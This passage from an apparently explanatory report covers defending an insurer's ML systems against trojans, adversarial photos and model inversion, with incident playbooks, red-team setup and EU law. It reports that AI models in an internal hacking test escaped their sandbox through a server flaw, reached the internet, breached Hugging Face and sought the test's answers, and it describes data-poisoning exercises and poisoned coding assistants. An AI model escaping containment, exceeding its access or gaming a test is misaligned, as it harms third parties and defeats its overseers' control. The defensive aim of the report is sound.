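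The published figures are not p-values. The formula in the paper's appendix gives the chance of getting one exact pattern of answers, which is small for almost any pattern, just as any particular hand of cards is unlikely. Some of the figures also contain arithmetic errors. Applying the test properly to the tables in the appendix gives very different results:

| Background | Published figure | Correct p-value |
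|---|---|---|
| Work experience in security | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Work experience in machine learning | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Work experience in privacy | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in machine learning | 0.056 | 0.07 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.73 |

None of the six links reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the links with education in security are no stronger than those with education in machine learning. Of the seven people with some education in security, one called security "extremely relevant" to machine learning, compared with three of the five without. Of the four with some education in machine learning, three called it extremely relevant, compared with one of the eight without. These differences run opposite to the paper's conclusion, but the groups are too small to show much.

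A sample of 12 could have revealed only a very large difference. Even if six of the seven people with security education had been worried about attacks, and only one of the five without, the p-value would still be 0.07. Kakkad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small to generalise to the industry and that many participants came from one university.

### Fifteen students and a poisoned chatbot

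The same paper describes an attempt to teach the subject through capture-the-flag exercises, in which players solve a technical puzzle to find a hidden code, or "flag". Such exercises are common in security education, but none of the 12 professionals had mentioned them as a way to learn about attacks on models. The researchers built two exercises and tried them on 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who received $50 each.

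The first exercise showed how a model changes when it learns from its users. Students typed sentences into a small text classifier, which retrained itself after each one. Their goal was to make it at least 80 per cent confident in all six test cases, and 12 of the 15 students succeeded. In the second exercise, they played a saboteur at a bakery whose chatbot learned from customers' messages. They had 15 minutes and access to the original training data, and had to poison the chatbot's training data so that it mistook a best-selling cookie for something else. Nobody succeeded, although about half said that 15 minutes was enough.

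The researchers asked for the students' opinions before and after. Interest in machine learning stayed the same. Afterwards, more students thought capture-the-flag exercises were a good way to learn about machine learning, and more rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. Agreement that the exercises are good for learning about security fell slightly.

These are changes in attitude, and the researchers did not test whether the students could recognise a poisoned dataset or protect a chatbot that learns from its users. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just spent half an hour attacking a model can easily guess which answer about security the researchers hope for. The students were security enthusiasts, and all but one had done capture-the-flag exercises before. Staff without that background, such as accountants or claims handlers, might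 react quite differently to a puzzle that nobody could solve.

Exercises like these may still be useful, because a person who has watched a chatbot learn something wrong from a few messages probably understands poisoning better than someone who has read a definition. For the insurer's staff, an exercise in detecting poisoning would be closer to their real work. They could receive 1,000 labelled photos, a few dozen of them tampered with, and have to find out which clerk was responsible.

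### What people do with bad advice from a machine

Experiments with programmers are better evidence of behaviour because they record what people do instead of what they say. Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, gave 30 professional developers three programming tasks. Some used an assistant resembling ChatGPT that the researchers had poisoned to suggest insecure code. These developers put insecure code into their programs more often than those who used a simpler code-completion tool or no tool.

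Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers Security Behavior*, ran a similar experiment in which 76 freelance developers had to write code for storing passwords. Three of the four conditions included a manipulated assistant that recommended MD5, an old method that is no longer safe for passwords. The researchers tested whether security reminders, warnings about insecure suggestions, and official guidelines on storing passwords would help. They found that developers trusted the assistant's code highly even when its suggestions were insecure.

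Both experiments are relevant to the insurer, although neither is about photos or letters. The programmers were reviewing output in their own field and still accepted bad suggestions. A clerk who approves 80 drafts a day from the letter writer has less time for each one and may see nothing wrong with a fluent letter that promises too much. The engineers who maintain the photo classifier may use a coding assistant to write its training program, and that assistant could contain a trojan.

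Older experiments on software security help explain why knowledge is not enough. According to a review by Boenisch and colleagues, computer science students used security measures significantly more often only when the researchers explicitly asked them to, and knowing about good practice did not guarantee secure code. A survey of about 200 app developers found that awareness of privacy did not predict how well their apps protected it. Another experiment found that developers made more privacy-preserving choices when their programming tools steered them that way.

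These results favour building the check into the task. For example, the insurer's approval screen could highlight every name and number in a draft letter that is missing from the case file, and require the clerk to confirm each one. On this evidence, that is more likely to change what clerks do than telling them once a year that language models sometimes reveal other customers' details, although nobody has compared the two for letters.

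### Signs that knowledge helps

The best evidence in favour of training comes from Grosse and colleagues. The 40 respondents who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about each real attack than the other 99, and their organisations had significantly more precautions, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and procedures for responding to incidents. These respondents were no more or less likely to have experienced an attack.

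Knowledge may have led to the precautions, but the reverse is also possible. A company that takes security seriously hires people who know about it, and an employee who has to write a fail-safe plan learns about the attacks by writing it. The researchers compare the link between knowledge and concern to the chicken and the egg. People are also poor judges of their own knowledge. In the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues, one person who claimed to know the subject well spoke as if poisoning affected only neural networks, while another who claimed no knowledge correctly explained how an outsider could copy a model by sending it 100,000 images.

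Existing courses could be much better. Mink's interviewees described company security training that covered passwords, phishing and access to data, but never attacks on models. Three had heard about such attacks at university. Each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a specific defence.

Towards the end of the interviews, Mink's team explained the attacks with a definition and examples. Several people immediately misunderstood what an attacker needs or which defences work, and only detailed discussion cleared this up. This suggests that a short talk or a page of definitions could leave staff with false confidence, and that they need to discuss their own systems with someone who can correct them. The evidence is weak, because the interviewers judged the improvement during the conversation and did not test anyone later.

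In a sensible first session for the insurer, a data scientist, a claims handler and a security analyst would look together at a diagram of the photo classifier, from the labelling contractor to the payment. For each attack, they would work out what the attacker needs, who would see the first sign and what that person should do. This addresses the two most common faults in the interviews, which were confusing these attacks with ordinary break-ins and not knowing other people's parts of the pipeline. It would take an experiment to find out whether the session helps staff catch an attack.

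### How to test whether training works

A useful trial would measure how well staff detect attacks before and after training, and would include a comparison group. Suppose several insurers together recruit 180 claims handlers and data staff. A random half take a two-hour course on the three attacks, and the other half take an ordinary security course of the same length, so that extra attention alone cannot explain a difference in detection.

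Each person examines 100 items from everyday work before the course, a week afterwards and six months later. The items include claim photos, batches of labels, and drafts from a letter writer. Twenty contain a staged attack, such as an altered photo, a set of labels with a trigger, or a draft with another customer's phone number. The items differ each time, and the marker does not know which course the person took.

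The score has to include false alarms. Before the course, someone might catch 6 of the 20 attacks and wrongly flag 2 of the 80 clean items. Afterwards, the same person might catch 12 attacks but flag 16 clean items, raising the false-positive rate from 2.5 to 20 per cent. If the insurer receives 1,000 photos a week and nearly all are genuine, that means about 200 false alarms a week instead of 25.

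The trial's organisers could set a pass mark in advance, such as catching at least half of the attacks while wrongly flagging no more than four clean items. If 30 per cent of people would pass without the special course and 50 per cent would pass with it, the trial would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With six people in each group, even a difference of four passes to none would not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

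Two problems could distort the results. Colleagues who sit together will discuss the course, so it may be better to assign whole offices to one course or the other, although this requires more people. People also look more carefully than usual when they take a test, so the organisers should also put a few staged cases into normal work without notice, with safeguards that keep them from triggering a payment, reaching a customer or entering a training set.

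An insurer with 40 relevant employees could not run the full trial, but it could train half of them in spring and the rest in autumn, and plant the same staged cases for both groups in summer. Although the result would be too uncertain to publish as proof, it would show the insurer which attacks its staff miss and whether those who notice something know whom to tell.

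## Who should do what, before and after an attack is suspected?

A claims handler who notices an odd write-off needs to know whom to tell, and the person they tell needs the authority to stop payments. An organisation can arrange both in advance by dividing the work into jobs and assigning each to a named person and a deputy.

### Nine jobs

NICE, a cybersecurity education programme at NIST, publishes a framework that breaks security work into roles, and each role into tasks, knowledge and skills. The table below uses the framework's wording where it fits the insurer. The skills in quotation marks come from *NICE Framework v2.2.0* (a reference list for protection and defence roles), NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025), and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The other skills are plain descriptions.

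| Job | Attacks it mainly concerns | One task | Skill it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data steward | Trojan, inversion | Keep a hashed record of what went into each training set | "implementing one-way hash functions" |
| Labelling manager | Trojan | Have a second contractor relabel a random share of photos, and investigate disagreements | "performing data analysis" |
| Machine-learning engineer | All three | Keep earlier model versions ready to run, and repeat the attack tests on each new one | Training models and measuring how they fail |
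| Security analyst | All three | Search the logs for runs of similar uploads, prompts about strangers and unexplained file changes | "performing log file analysis" |
| Red team | All three | Try each attack on a copy of the system and report which check should have stopped it | "developing and analyzing attack paths" |
| Buyer of outside models | Trojan | Find out who made a model and from what, before anyone downloads it | "evaluating supplier trustworthiness" |
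| Privacy officer | Inversion | Work out whose details a leak may have exposed | "performing damage assessments" |
| Accountable executive | All three | Decide when to take a model out of service | "crisis management" |
| Ordinary user | All three | Save the exact photo, message or draft that looked wrong, and report it | Recognising a wrong answer in their own field |

One person can hold several of these jobs, but some combinations undermine the checks. An engineer who also acts as the red team will tend to test for the weaknesses they considered when building the model. A labelling manager whose bonus depends on fast deliveries has a reason not to look closely at disagreements over labels, so somebody else should also see the disagreement figures.

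Before any attack, the executive can set a rule for who may act on a suspicion. For example, any handler may hold a payment, and the security analyst on duty may switch the photo classifier off for a day without asking permission. Without a rule, staff will tend to wait for proof, because taking the classifier offline costs money at once, while leaving a trojan in place costs money only if someone uses it.

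### What the official list of skills covers

The part of the framework closest to these attacks is a "competency area" called AI Security. Version 2.1.0, from December 2025, gave it 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. NIST wrote 31 of the knowledge statements and seven of the skill statements for that release. The other 52 were already in the general catalogue, written for other security work, which is encouraging for an employer that hopes to retrain its existing staff.

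The same release changed the description of the area. The earlier version, which CISA reproduces, covered the ability to secure AI against cyberattacks and to contain it where organisations use it. The new version covers understanding AI systems and using them "in a secure manner", which is broad enough that a person could meet it by knowing not to paste customers' letters into a public chatbot. An employer who wants someone to search a model for triggers should ask for that in the job advertisement rather than rely on the name of the area.

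NIST calls this competency area a broad, basic set of statements in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*. It is not a job, and NIST plans to add AI to the work roles separately. An organisation would call on two roles after an attack, incident response and digital forensics. *NICE Framework v2.2.0* lists 239 different statements across the two, and still none mentions machine learning. The roles share only 48 statements, and forensics has another 133 of its own, so even an experienced incident responder can't simply take over the forensic work.

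NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) replaced version 2.1.0 in April 2026, and NIST's *Change Logs* list no further revision of AI Security. The new version does help buyers of outside models by adding a work role, with 35 new statements, for managing risks in the supply chain of technology products.

### Where the skills can come from

Few people on the job market have been trained for this work. The US National Security Agency approves college programmes in using AI for cybersecurity and in securing AI itself. By July 2026, ten colleges had an approved programme in the first subject and three in the second, according to NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026). The core of the securing-AI programme includes deep learning, advanced mathematics and a unit on adversarial learning. Three colleges will not supply many graduates for some years, although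 people also learn the subject in other degrees and at work.

The same NIST presentation includes survey results from ISC2, a professional body for security staff. These are not official statistics, and ISC2 sells training and certificates, so it has an interest in reporting shortages. Roughly two thirds of respondents reported a shortage of security staff in both 2024 and 2025. In 2025, 59 per cent said their organisation had a critical or significant need for skills, up from 44 per cent a year earlier. Respondents named AI most often as the skill their teams lacked (41 per cent), ahead of cloud security (36 per cent), while 22 per cent named digital forensics and incident response. The answer "AI" could mean using it or protecting it, so these figures don't show how many organisations lack someone who understands trojans.

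Security staff are the obvious choice to retrain for the analyst's job because they already know how to preserve evidence, read logs and work out what an intruder touched. However, they are less likely to know why a model with normal accuracy can still contain a trojan, or why a valid user can extract a customer's details without breaking in. Engineers could be retrained instead, and can run a trigger search or a canary test after some study. But many have never handled evidence, and they may try to fix a faulty model as soon as they find it, which destroys the copy an investigator needs.

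A mixed team avoids most of these problems and is probably the best arrangement for the insurer. It doesn't need a new department. One analyst and one engineer could spend a day a month together on the photo classifier and the letter writer. The data steward and a claims handler could join them when the work concerns labels or drafts. The weakness is that this depends on two people, who may both be on holiday in the same week.

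Outside testers bring experience from many systems and have no stake in the model's success. But they leave when the contract ends, and they see only what the client shows them. If the insurer gives them the finished classifier but not the labelling records, they can't determine whether a dishonest clerk could mislabel training data without being caught.

The insurer can rely on suppliers for some things, such as checking an open-weight model's original training text, which the model's developer is much better placed to do. But no supplier can check the insurer's own 20,000 letters or decide which claims staff should have access to the letter writer. A supplier that finds a flaw in its own product may also be slow to mention it.

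#### What a firm of 50 can do

A firm with 50 employees will have no red team and perhaps one engineer, but it can still do a lot without specialist knowledge. It can list the models it uses, download them only from the developers' own accounts, store a hash of each file somewhere its administrators can't edit, keep the previous version, and limit who may query any model trained on personal data. It can also practise working for a day without the model, because the director will be reluctant to switch off a suspect model if nobody can do the work by hand.

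Scanning weights for a trojan, setting the noise for differential privacy and investigating an intruder on the network all need a specialist. A small firm should find one and agree on a price and response time in advance, because comparing quotations is harder during an attack. For many small firms, the cheapest protection is not to fine-tune on personal data at all. They can instead give a general model the facts of each case with the request, so that its weights contain none of the firm's personal data to leak.

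### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The company's account of its response is the most useful public example for anyone planning their own. The intruder did not use an adversarial, inversion or trojan attack, but it got in through a dataset, and every organisation that trains models has to open datasets.

Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset made those servers run code in two ways, through a loader that accepts a program supplied with the data and through a flaw in how the software filled in a configuration file. This gave the intruder control of one processing machine. The intruder then gained wider control of the underlying server, collected passwords and keys for cloud services, and moved into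 several internal groups of computers.

The intruder was an AI agent system. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts roughly 17,600 reconstructed actions between 9 and 13 July, peaking at 7,677 on Saturday the 11th. About two thirds of the actions took place that weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

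Hugging Face uses a language model to sort the alerts from its security software, and it helped to catch the intrusion from several signals that together looked suspicious. Staff then tried to analyse the full log of the intruder's actions with AI agents, first using leading commercial models over the internet. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

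Hugging Face published its account of the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried it out during an internal test of their hacking ability, while looking for the answers to the test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before OpenAI's announcement.

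David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, responded to the blocked requests by writing that there was "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models perform freely, according to The Indian Express. But the breach also illustrates why a provider might want limits, because the intruding models had been running with their refusals reduced and without the filters OpenAI uses for public products. Hugging Face said the episode was no argument against safety measures. It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and check it, before an incident.

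An organisation can also get a provider's approval beforehand. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fewer restrictions. Prior approval suits an organisation that can't run a large model, but it still means sending the evidence to another company. The insurer's logs contain customers' letters, so a self-hosted model is the better choice if the insurer can afford the hardware. Its outside investigators may also be able to bring one. In either case, staff should try the model on an old log before an incident, to check that it doesn't refuse and that someone still knows how to start it.

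### Organising a red team

OpenAI's test was a red-team exercise in which the models escaped their test environment. They had no direct internet access, only a connection to an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI says the models found an unknown flaw in that server's software, used it to get further into the company's research network, and reached a machine with internet access. The models were not trying to do damage, and an engineer at Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent had behaved rather cautiously, but that would hardly reassure the owner of the systems it entered.

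It also took OpenAI some time to connect its own test with the break-in. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) gives the dates. On 19 July OpenAI linked the odd activity in its network to the hacking test. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the models had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The two companies realised only then they were investigating the same incident.

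Most organisations will not test anything so dangerous, but the same precautions work well on a smaller scale. The red team needs written permission that names the systems, the dates and a person who can stop the test at any hour. It should work on a copy of the system, with invented customer data, on machines that cannot connect to the real network. If it uses AI agents, someone outside the team should watch for unexpected connections, because the team will be looking at the results.

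The insurer's red team should test people and procedures as well as models. To test for trojans, it could change 90 labels in a fake delivery of photos and see whether the labelling manager, who isn't warned, catches them with the usual checks. If the delivery passes, the engineer trains a copy of the classifier on it and sees whether the scan finds anything. To test evasion, the team photographs a scratched car in different ways and submits the pictures through the upload page that claimants use. To test inversion, it uses an ordinary clerk's account to try to make the letter writer produce the canaries. Afterwards the team has to destroy the trojaned copy and add its hash to a list of files that must never go into service, so that nobody installs it by mistake.

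The red team should report to someone other than the manager who built the model. It should produce a list of failed checks, naming who will fix each one and by what date. If the team finds nothing two years in a row, it may be repeating the same few tests, and an outside tester is then worth the money.

### Supervising AI agents

AI agents already do much of the checking and log analysis in security teams, which has changed the work of the people on those teams. In ISC2's 2026 survey, nearly two thirds of respondents said they now spend more time reviewing AI output and deciding when to trust it. Forty per cent said they sometimes have to act on an AI system's security findings without understanding where those findings came from. Half said a human decision-maker is held accountable when such advice turns out to be wrong.

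A person could not have read the Hugging Face log in time. At 30 seconds an entry, reading its 17,600 actions would take about 147 hours, or 18 working days. So the supervisor has to judge the agent's work without redoing it.

Suppose an agent marks nearly all of the 17,600 entries as harmless, and an analyst checks 300 of those at random and finds no mistakes. The analyst can then be 95 per cent confident that the agent is wrong about fewer than 1 per cent of them. But that could still mean up to about 176 mistakes, and one of them might be the theft of an administrator's password. Random checks are therefore a poor way to find a single serious mistake, though they do show whether an agent is generally accurate.

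Planted entries help show what the agent misses. Before the agent starts, a colleague adds 20 invented events to its copy of the log, such as a download of the letter archive at three in the morning, and keeps a list of them. If the agent reports only 12, the analyst knows that it misses things and roughly what kind. The agent should also give the line of the log behind every finding, so that a person can look it up. Part of any attack log is text the attacker wrote, which may include instructions meant for the analysing model. An agent that can only read a copy of the log, and can't delete files or close alerts, will do less harm if it follows them.

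This kind of supervision requires someone who could do the task by hand, and such people may become harder to find. In the same survey, 56 per cent said that AI had reduced the need for entry-level security staff in the past year, while 12 per cent saw more demand. People usually learn to recognise strange log entries in those entry-level jobs. The insurer could have a junior analyst review a small part of each log without help and compare the result with the agent's, which would both train the analyst and test the agent.

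### A suspected trojan, hour by hour

A claims handler doing a random check sees that the classifier has labelled a scratched car a write-off with a score of 0.98. The car has a yellow sticker on the door. The handler remembers a similar photo from the week before and calls the security analyst.

In the first hour, the analyst stops automatic payment of write-offs, which protects the money without altering the evidence. Then the engineer copies the classifier's weights, its surrounding code and settings, the training photos with every version of their labels, the original uploads, and the logs of who changed what. The engineer records who made each copy and when, and stores a hash of each copy outside the network. The engineer also turns off scheduled retraining and the automatic deletion of old logs, either of which could destroy evidence overnight. If an intruder may have been on the server,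 nobody should restart it until a specialist has copied its memory, because restarting erases the memory.

Nobody calls the labelling contractor yet, because whoever answers might have changed the labels or might innocently "correct" them. The analyst blocks new deliveries and suspends the contractor's access. The privacy officer joins now, since some legal reporting deadlines may already be running.

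In **hours two to four**, the plan is to switch to a trusted earlier version, but the insurer doesn't yet know which versions it can trust. Handlers can sort the photos by hand while it finds out. At 1,000 photos a week and three minutes a photo, that is about ten hours' work a day, or slightly more than one full-time person. An organisation with a hundred times as many photos couldn't do this and might have to risk using an old version, with a person checking every large payment.

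Meanwhile, the engineer digitally adds the yellow sticker to 100 clean photos of lightly damaged cars and runs them through each saved version on an isolated machine. The January version labels two of them write-offs, while the April version and every later one label 93. The January version can therefore go back into service as a stopgap, but handlers still check its write-offs because the test can't detect triggers the team hasn't thought of.

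For the rest of Monday, the data steward uses the result of the same test to decide where to look. The steward compares the two lists of hashes and finds that 6,000 photos were added to the training set between January and April. Of these, 120 show a yellow sticker, and 90 of those are labelled "write-off" although the company's own assessors see light damage. The provenance record connects all 90 to one clerk's account. This doesn't prove that the clerk was responsible, because someone else may have used the password, so the analyst needs the login records before anyone makes an accusation.

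If the photos and labels had been clean but the hash of the running model had not matched the one recorded after training, that would have meant someone had replaced the weights. The insurer would then have had an intruder or a dishonest employee with high-level access. Its job would have been closer to the one Hugging Face faced, which was to close the way in, rebuild the affected machines, and change every password and key that might have been exposed. If even the oldest version of the model had responded to the sticker, the fault might have come from the public image model that the insurer started with, or it might have been a natural trojan.

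On Tuesday and Wednesday, four people check the roughly 1,200 write-offs the insurer has paid in the 20 weeks since the April version went into use. At three minutes each, this takes 60 hours. They find seven scratched cars with yellow stickers, from three addresses. The lawyers and the police will want those seven files with the original uploads.

The insurer can retrain the classifier rather than replace it, because it knows which data was bad and still has the rest. The engineer starts from the public image model, since the trojan might survive in the April weights. Removing only the 90 photos would not be enough, because the same account may have planted a second, unnoticed trigger. The company's assessors therefore relabel everything that came through the account. The new classifier has to pass the sticker test and run alongside the handlers for a week before it makes decisions.

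Replacing the letter-writing model is usually the safer choice. But if the trojan came from a few tampered letters, the insurer can delete them and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model.

On Tuesday, the insurer notifies the contractor's management in writing and asks the contractor to preserve its own records. The insurer also reports the seven claims to the police or the fraud authorities. Customers whose genuine write-offs are waiting need a short message saying that payment will take a few days longer, without an explanation of machine learning. If an intruder has read photos or letters, the insurer also has to consider telling the data protection authority and the people concerned.

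Hugging Face's disclosure is a good model for a public statement. The company published it three days after the last recorded activity and said it was still checking whether any customer data was involved. It listed what it had found and fixed, and advised users to replace their access keys. It did not guess who the attacker was, and a guess would almost certainly have been wrong.

### When the model has leaked

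In another case, a customer calls to say that a letter about a broken windscreen contains a stranger's phone number. The insurer can't undo that disclosure, whereas it can take a trojaned classifier out of service and reverse some of its decisions. Speed matters most for preventing another such letter, so staff switch off the letter-writing system or restrict it to drafts that a second person checks against the case file.

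An earlier version probably won't help, because it learned from the same letters. Staff still need to save the exact prompt, the draft, the model version and the settings, so they can repeat the request on an isolated machine. If the original downloaded model gives the same number, the number came from the developer's training text. If only the fine-tuned model gives it, the number came from one of the 20,000 letters, or the model may have invented a number that happens to belong to someone.

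The insurer should next establish the extent of the leak. If ten clerks each approved 80 drafts a day for 60 working days, 48,000 letters have gone out. Software can compare each letter with its case file and flag names and numbers that don't belong there, and people can read the few hundred it flags. The insurer should warn anyone whose details appeared in someone else's letter, because they may not know the letter exists. It should also ask the recipient to destroy the letter, though it can't check that this happens.

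If a thief has copied the file of fine-tuned weights, searching the old letters won't show whose details are exposed. The thief can query the copy for years, so the privacy officer has to treat everyone in the training letters as possibly affected. That requires the data steward's log to list customers as well as files, especially if the insurer has deleted the letters. The insurer can make exposed policy numbers useless by issuing new ones and no longer accepting the old ones as proof of identity over the phone, but it has no such remedy for an exposed address or injury.

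Preserving evidence also conflicts with protecting people here, because the evidence is the leaked data. A reasonable compromise is to keep one encrypted copy that only two named people can open, and to set a date for deleting it. The replacement model needs to be fine-tuned on cleaner letters, because using the same ones again would cause the same leak.

### When the input was adversarial

If the scratched car had no sticker and an inspection showed that someone had altered the photo's pixels, the classifier itself would be unchanged. The insurer would have no bad data to find and nothing to restore, and an earlier version might well make the same mistake.

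The handler saves the original photo upload and its hash as evidence, holds the payment and orders an inspection by a garage that the insurer chooses. The analyst searches all accounts for similar pictures and for long runs of near-identical uploads. A long run suggests trial and error against the insurer's own system, whereas a single perfect attempt suggests practice on a substitute model or a stolen copy of the weights, so in that case the analyst should check who has read the weights file.

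The classifier can usually stay in use while this goes on, as long as a person checks every write-off. The insurer should tell the claimant as little as possible about how it noticed. "We need to inspect the car" is true and doesn't reveal the method, whereas a letter explaining that the photo failed a sharpness test would help with the next attempt. The insurer seldom needs to tell other customers, unless the attacker used their accounts.

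## What do laws and standards require?

The European Union's AI Act will require protection against all three attacks only in systems it classes as high-risk, and not before December 2027. The insurer's two systems probably fall outside that class. Data-protection law already covers both systems, because customers' letters and claims photos are personal data. Most other instruments that deal with these attacks are voluntary, and several are still drafts.

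### The AI Act's list of attacks

The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

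The article doesn't use the words "trojan" or "inversion", but it covers inversion as a confidentiality attack and trojans as poisoning. A trojan planted through training examples is data poisoning, and one that arrives in a downloaded model is model poisoning. The article describes model poisoning as an attack on pre-trained components, so an intruder's edits to the weights of a finished classifier don't quite fit the term, though the general duty to withstand attacks still applies. A natural trojan, such as the red fence, probably counts as a model flaw.

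The words "unauthorised third parties" may not cover insiders. A provider might argue that they exclude the labelling contractor's clerk, who has permission to label photos and abuses it. Relying on that argument would be risky, because the list of attacks mentions data poisoning without limiting who does it.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to both accidental and deliberate changes. The Act deals with the two separately, covering errors and faults in Article 15(4) and attacks in Article 15(5). A provider must therefore deal with a run of wrong answers even if it can't tell whether drift or an attack caused them.

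Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of security but sets no minimum score. The Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness.

### Who has to comply, and when

The Act treats a system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, or if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one. According to the wording in *Essential Services Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the only insurance uses Annex III covers are risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Sorting photos of damaged cars and drafting letters about motor claims are not on the list.

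A model that set life-insurance premiums would be high-risk. If the insurer built the model for its own use, it would be the "provider" and would have to meet Article 15, even if it never sold the model. If it bought the model, it would normally be only the "deployer", with lighter duties.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules without changing the text of Article 15. The rules would have applied from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products such as medical devices. These dates do not depend on whether technical standards are ready, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

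Systems already in use before those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An insurer could therefore put a life-pricing model into service in November 2027 and keep it outside Article 15 for years by leaving its design unchanged. This unfortunately encourages insurers to keep old models, whose weaknesses may go unfixed.

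The amended Article 25(4) of the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Free, open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose AI models. An insurer that built a system for pricing life insurance on a downloaded language model would therefore need a written agreement with the model's developer, and it is not clear that every developer of an open-weight model would sign one.

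Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including publishing a summary of their training content. If there is a summary for the original model behind its letter writer, the insurer can read it. The summary may show which kinds of website the developer used, but the insurer won't be able to use it to find 250 poisoned documents.

Some products can meet the security part of Article 15 by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software. The Act takes full effect in December 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026). These products meet Article 15's security requirements only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them, so a buyer should check whether the declaration addresses poisoned data and adversarial inputs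 or only passwords and updates.

### Training data and staff knowledge

Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to record where their data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it, and to keep the datasets as free of errors as possible. The article is mainly about quality and bias and does not mention sabotage. Ninety false labels among 20,000 photos are an error rate of 0.45 per cent, which might well pass a quality check. The records could still help trace the false labels to one clerk later.

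The Omnibus also added Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers of any AI system use sensitive data, such as health details, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must restrict and document access, delete the data afterwards and keep it from other parties. The insurer could use this exception to test whether its letter writer treats disabled customers worse than others, but it could not send their health details to an outside labelling contractor.

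Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies to the insurer because it covers every provider and deployer, whatever the risk. It originally required them to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. The Commission proposed dropping the duty on companies, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but Parliament and the member states kept a weaker version. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but Article 4 explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level in any individual.

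In practice, complying with Article 4 means documenting training rather than certifying each person's competence, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). A general chatbot course that doesn't cover trojans could satisfy it. The duty extends to outsiders who operate or use a system on the organisation's behalf, but it may not cover a clerk who labels data for a classifier, because the clerk helps to build the system rather than operate it. Article 26(2) is stricter and will require deployers of high-risk systems to have competent, trained people oversee those systems.

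National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. In practice, enforcement can begin only once a country has set up its authority (Data Protection Report, 2026).

### When a leak becomes a legal matter

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, applies whatever risk class an AI system has under the AI Act. According to *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training module for data protection officers, Article 32 of the GDPR requires security that matches the risk of the processing, both when an organisation designs a system and when it uses one. At the insurer, this requirement covers the letters, the claims photos, the stored embeddings and the logs of prompts and answers.

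A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. An organisation must tell its data-protection authority about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the organisation must tell them too.

The three attacks fit this definition to different degrees. A letter that contains a stranger's phone number is a disclosure even if nobody attacked the model. If the letter went to one honest customer, the insurer might only have to record the disclosure internally, but it would have to do more if hundreds of letters contained details of injuries. False labels on customers' photos might count as altered personal data, so the privacy officer should get legal advice on a trojan as well. An adversarial photo usually costs the insurer money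 without exposing anyone's data, so it would not normally trigger the 72-hour deadline.

These rules may become looser. In November 2025 the Commission proposed requiring organisations to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches, within 96 hours. The Council, which represents the member states, has agreed its own position on simplifying data-protection and cyber reporting rules, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Until a new law takes effect, the insurer should plan for the current 72-hour deadline.

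EU insurers must also comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to most financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to manage computer risks, report major incidents and include security in staff training. The act does not specifically address attacks on AI models, but a trojan that stopped claims processing for a week could be a reportable incident.

#### Does the model itself hold personal data?

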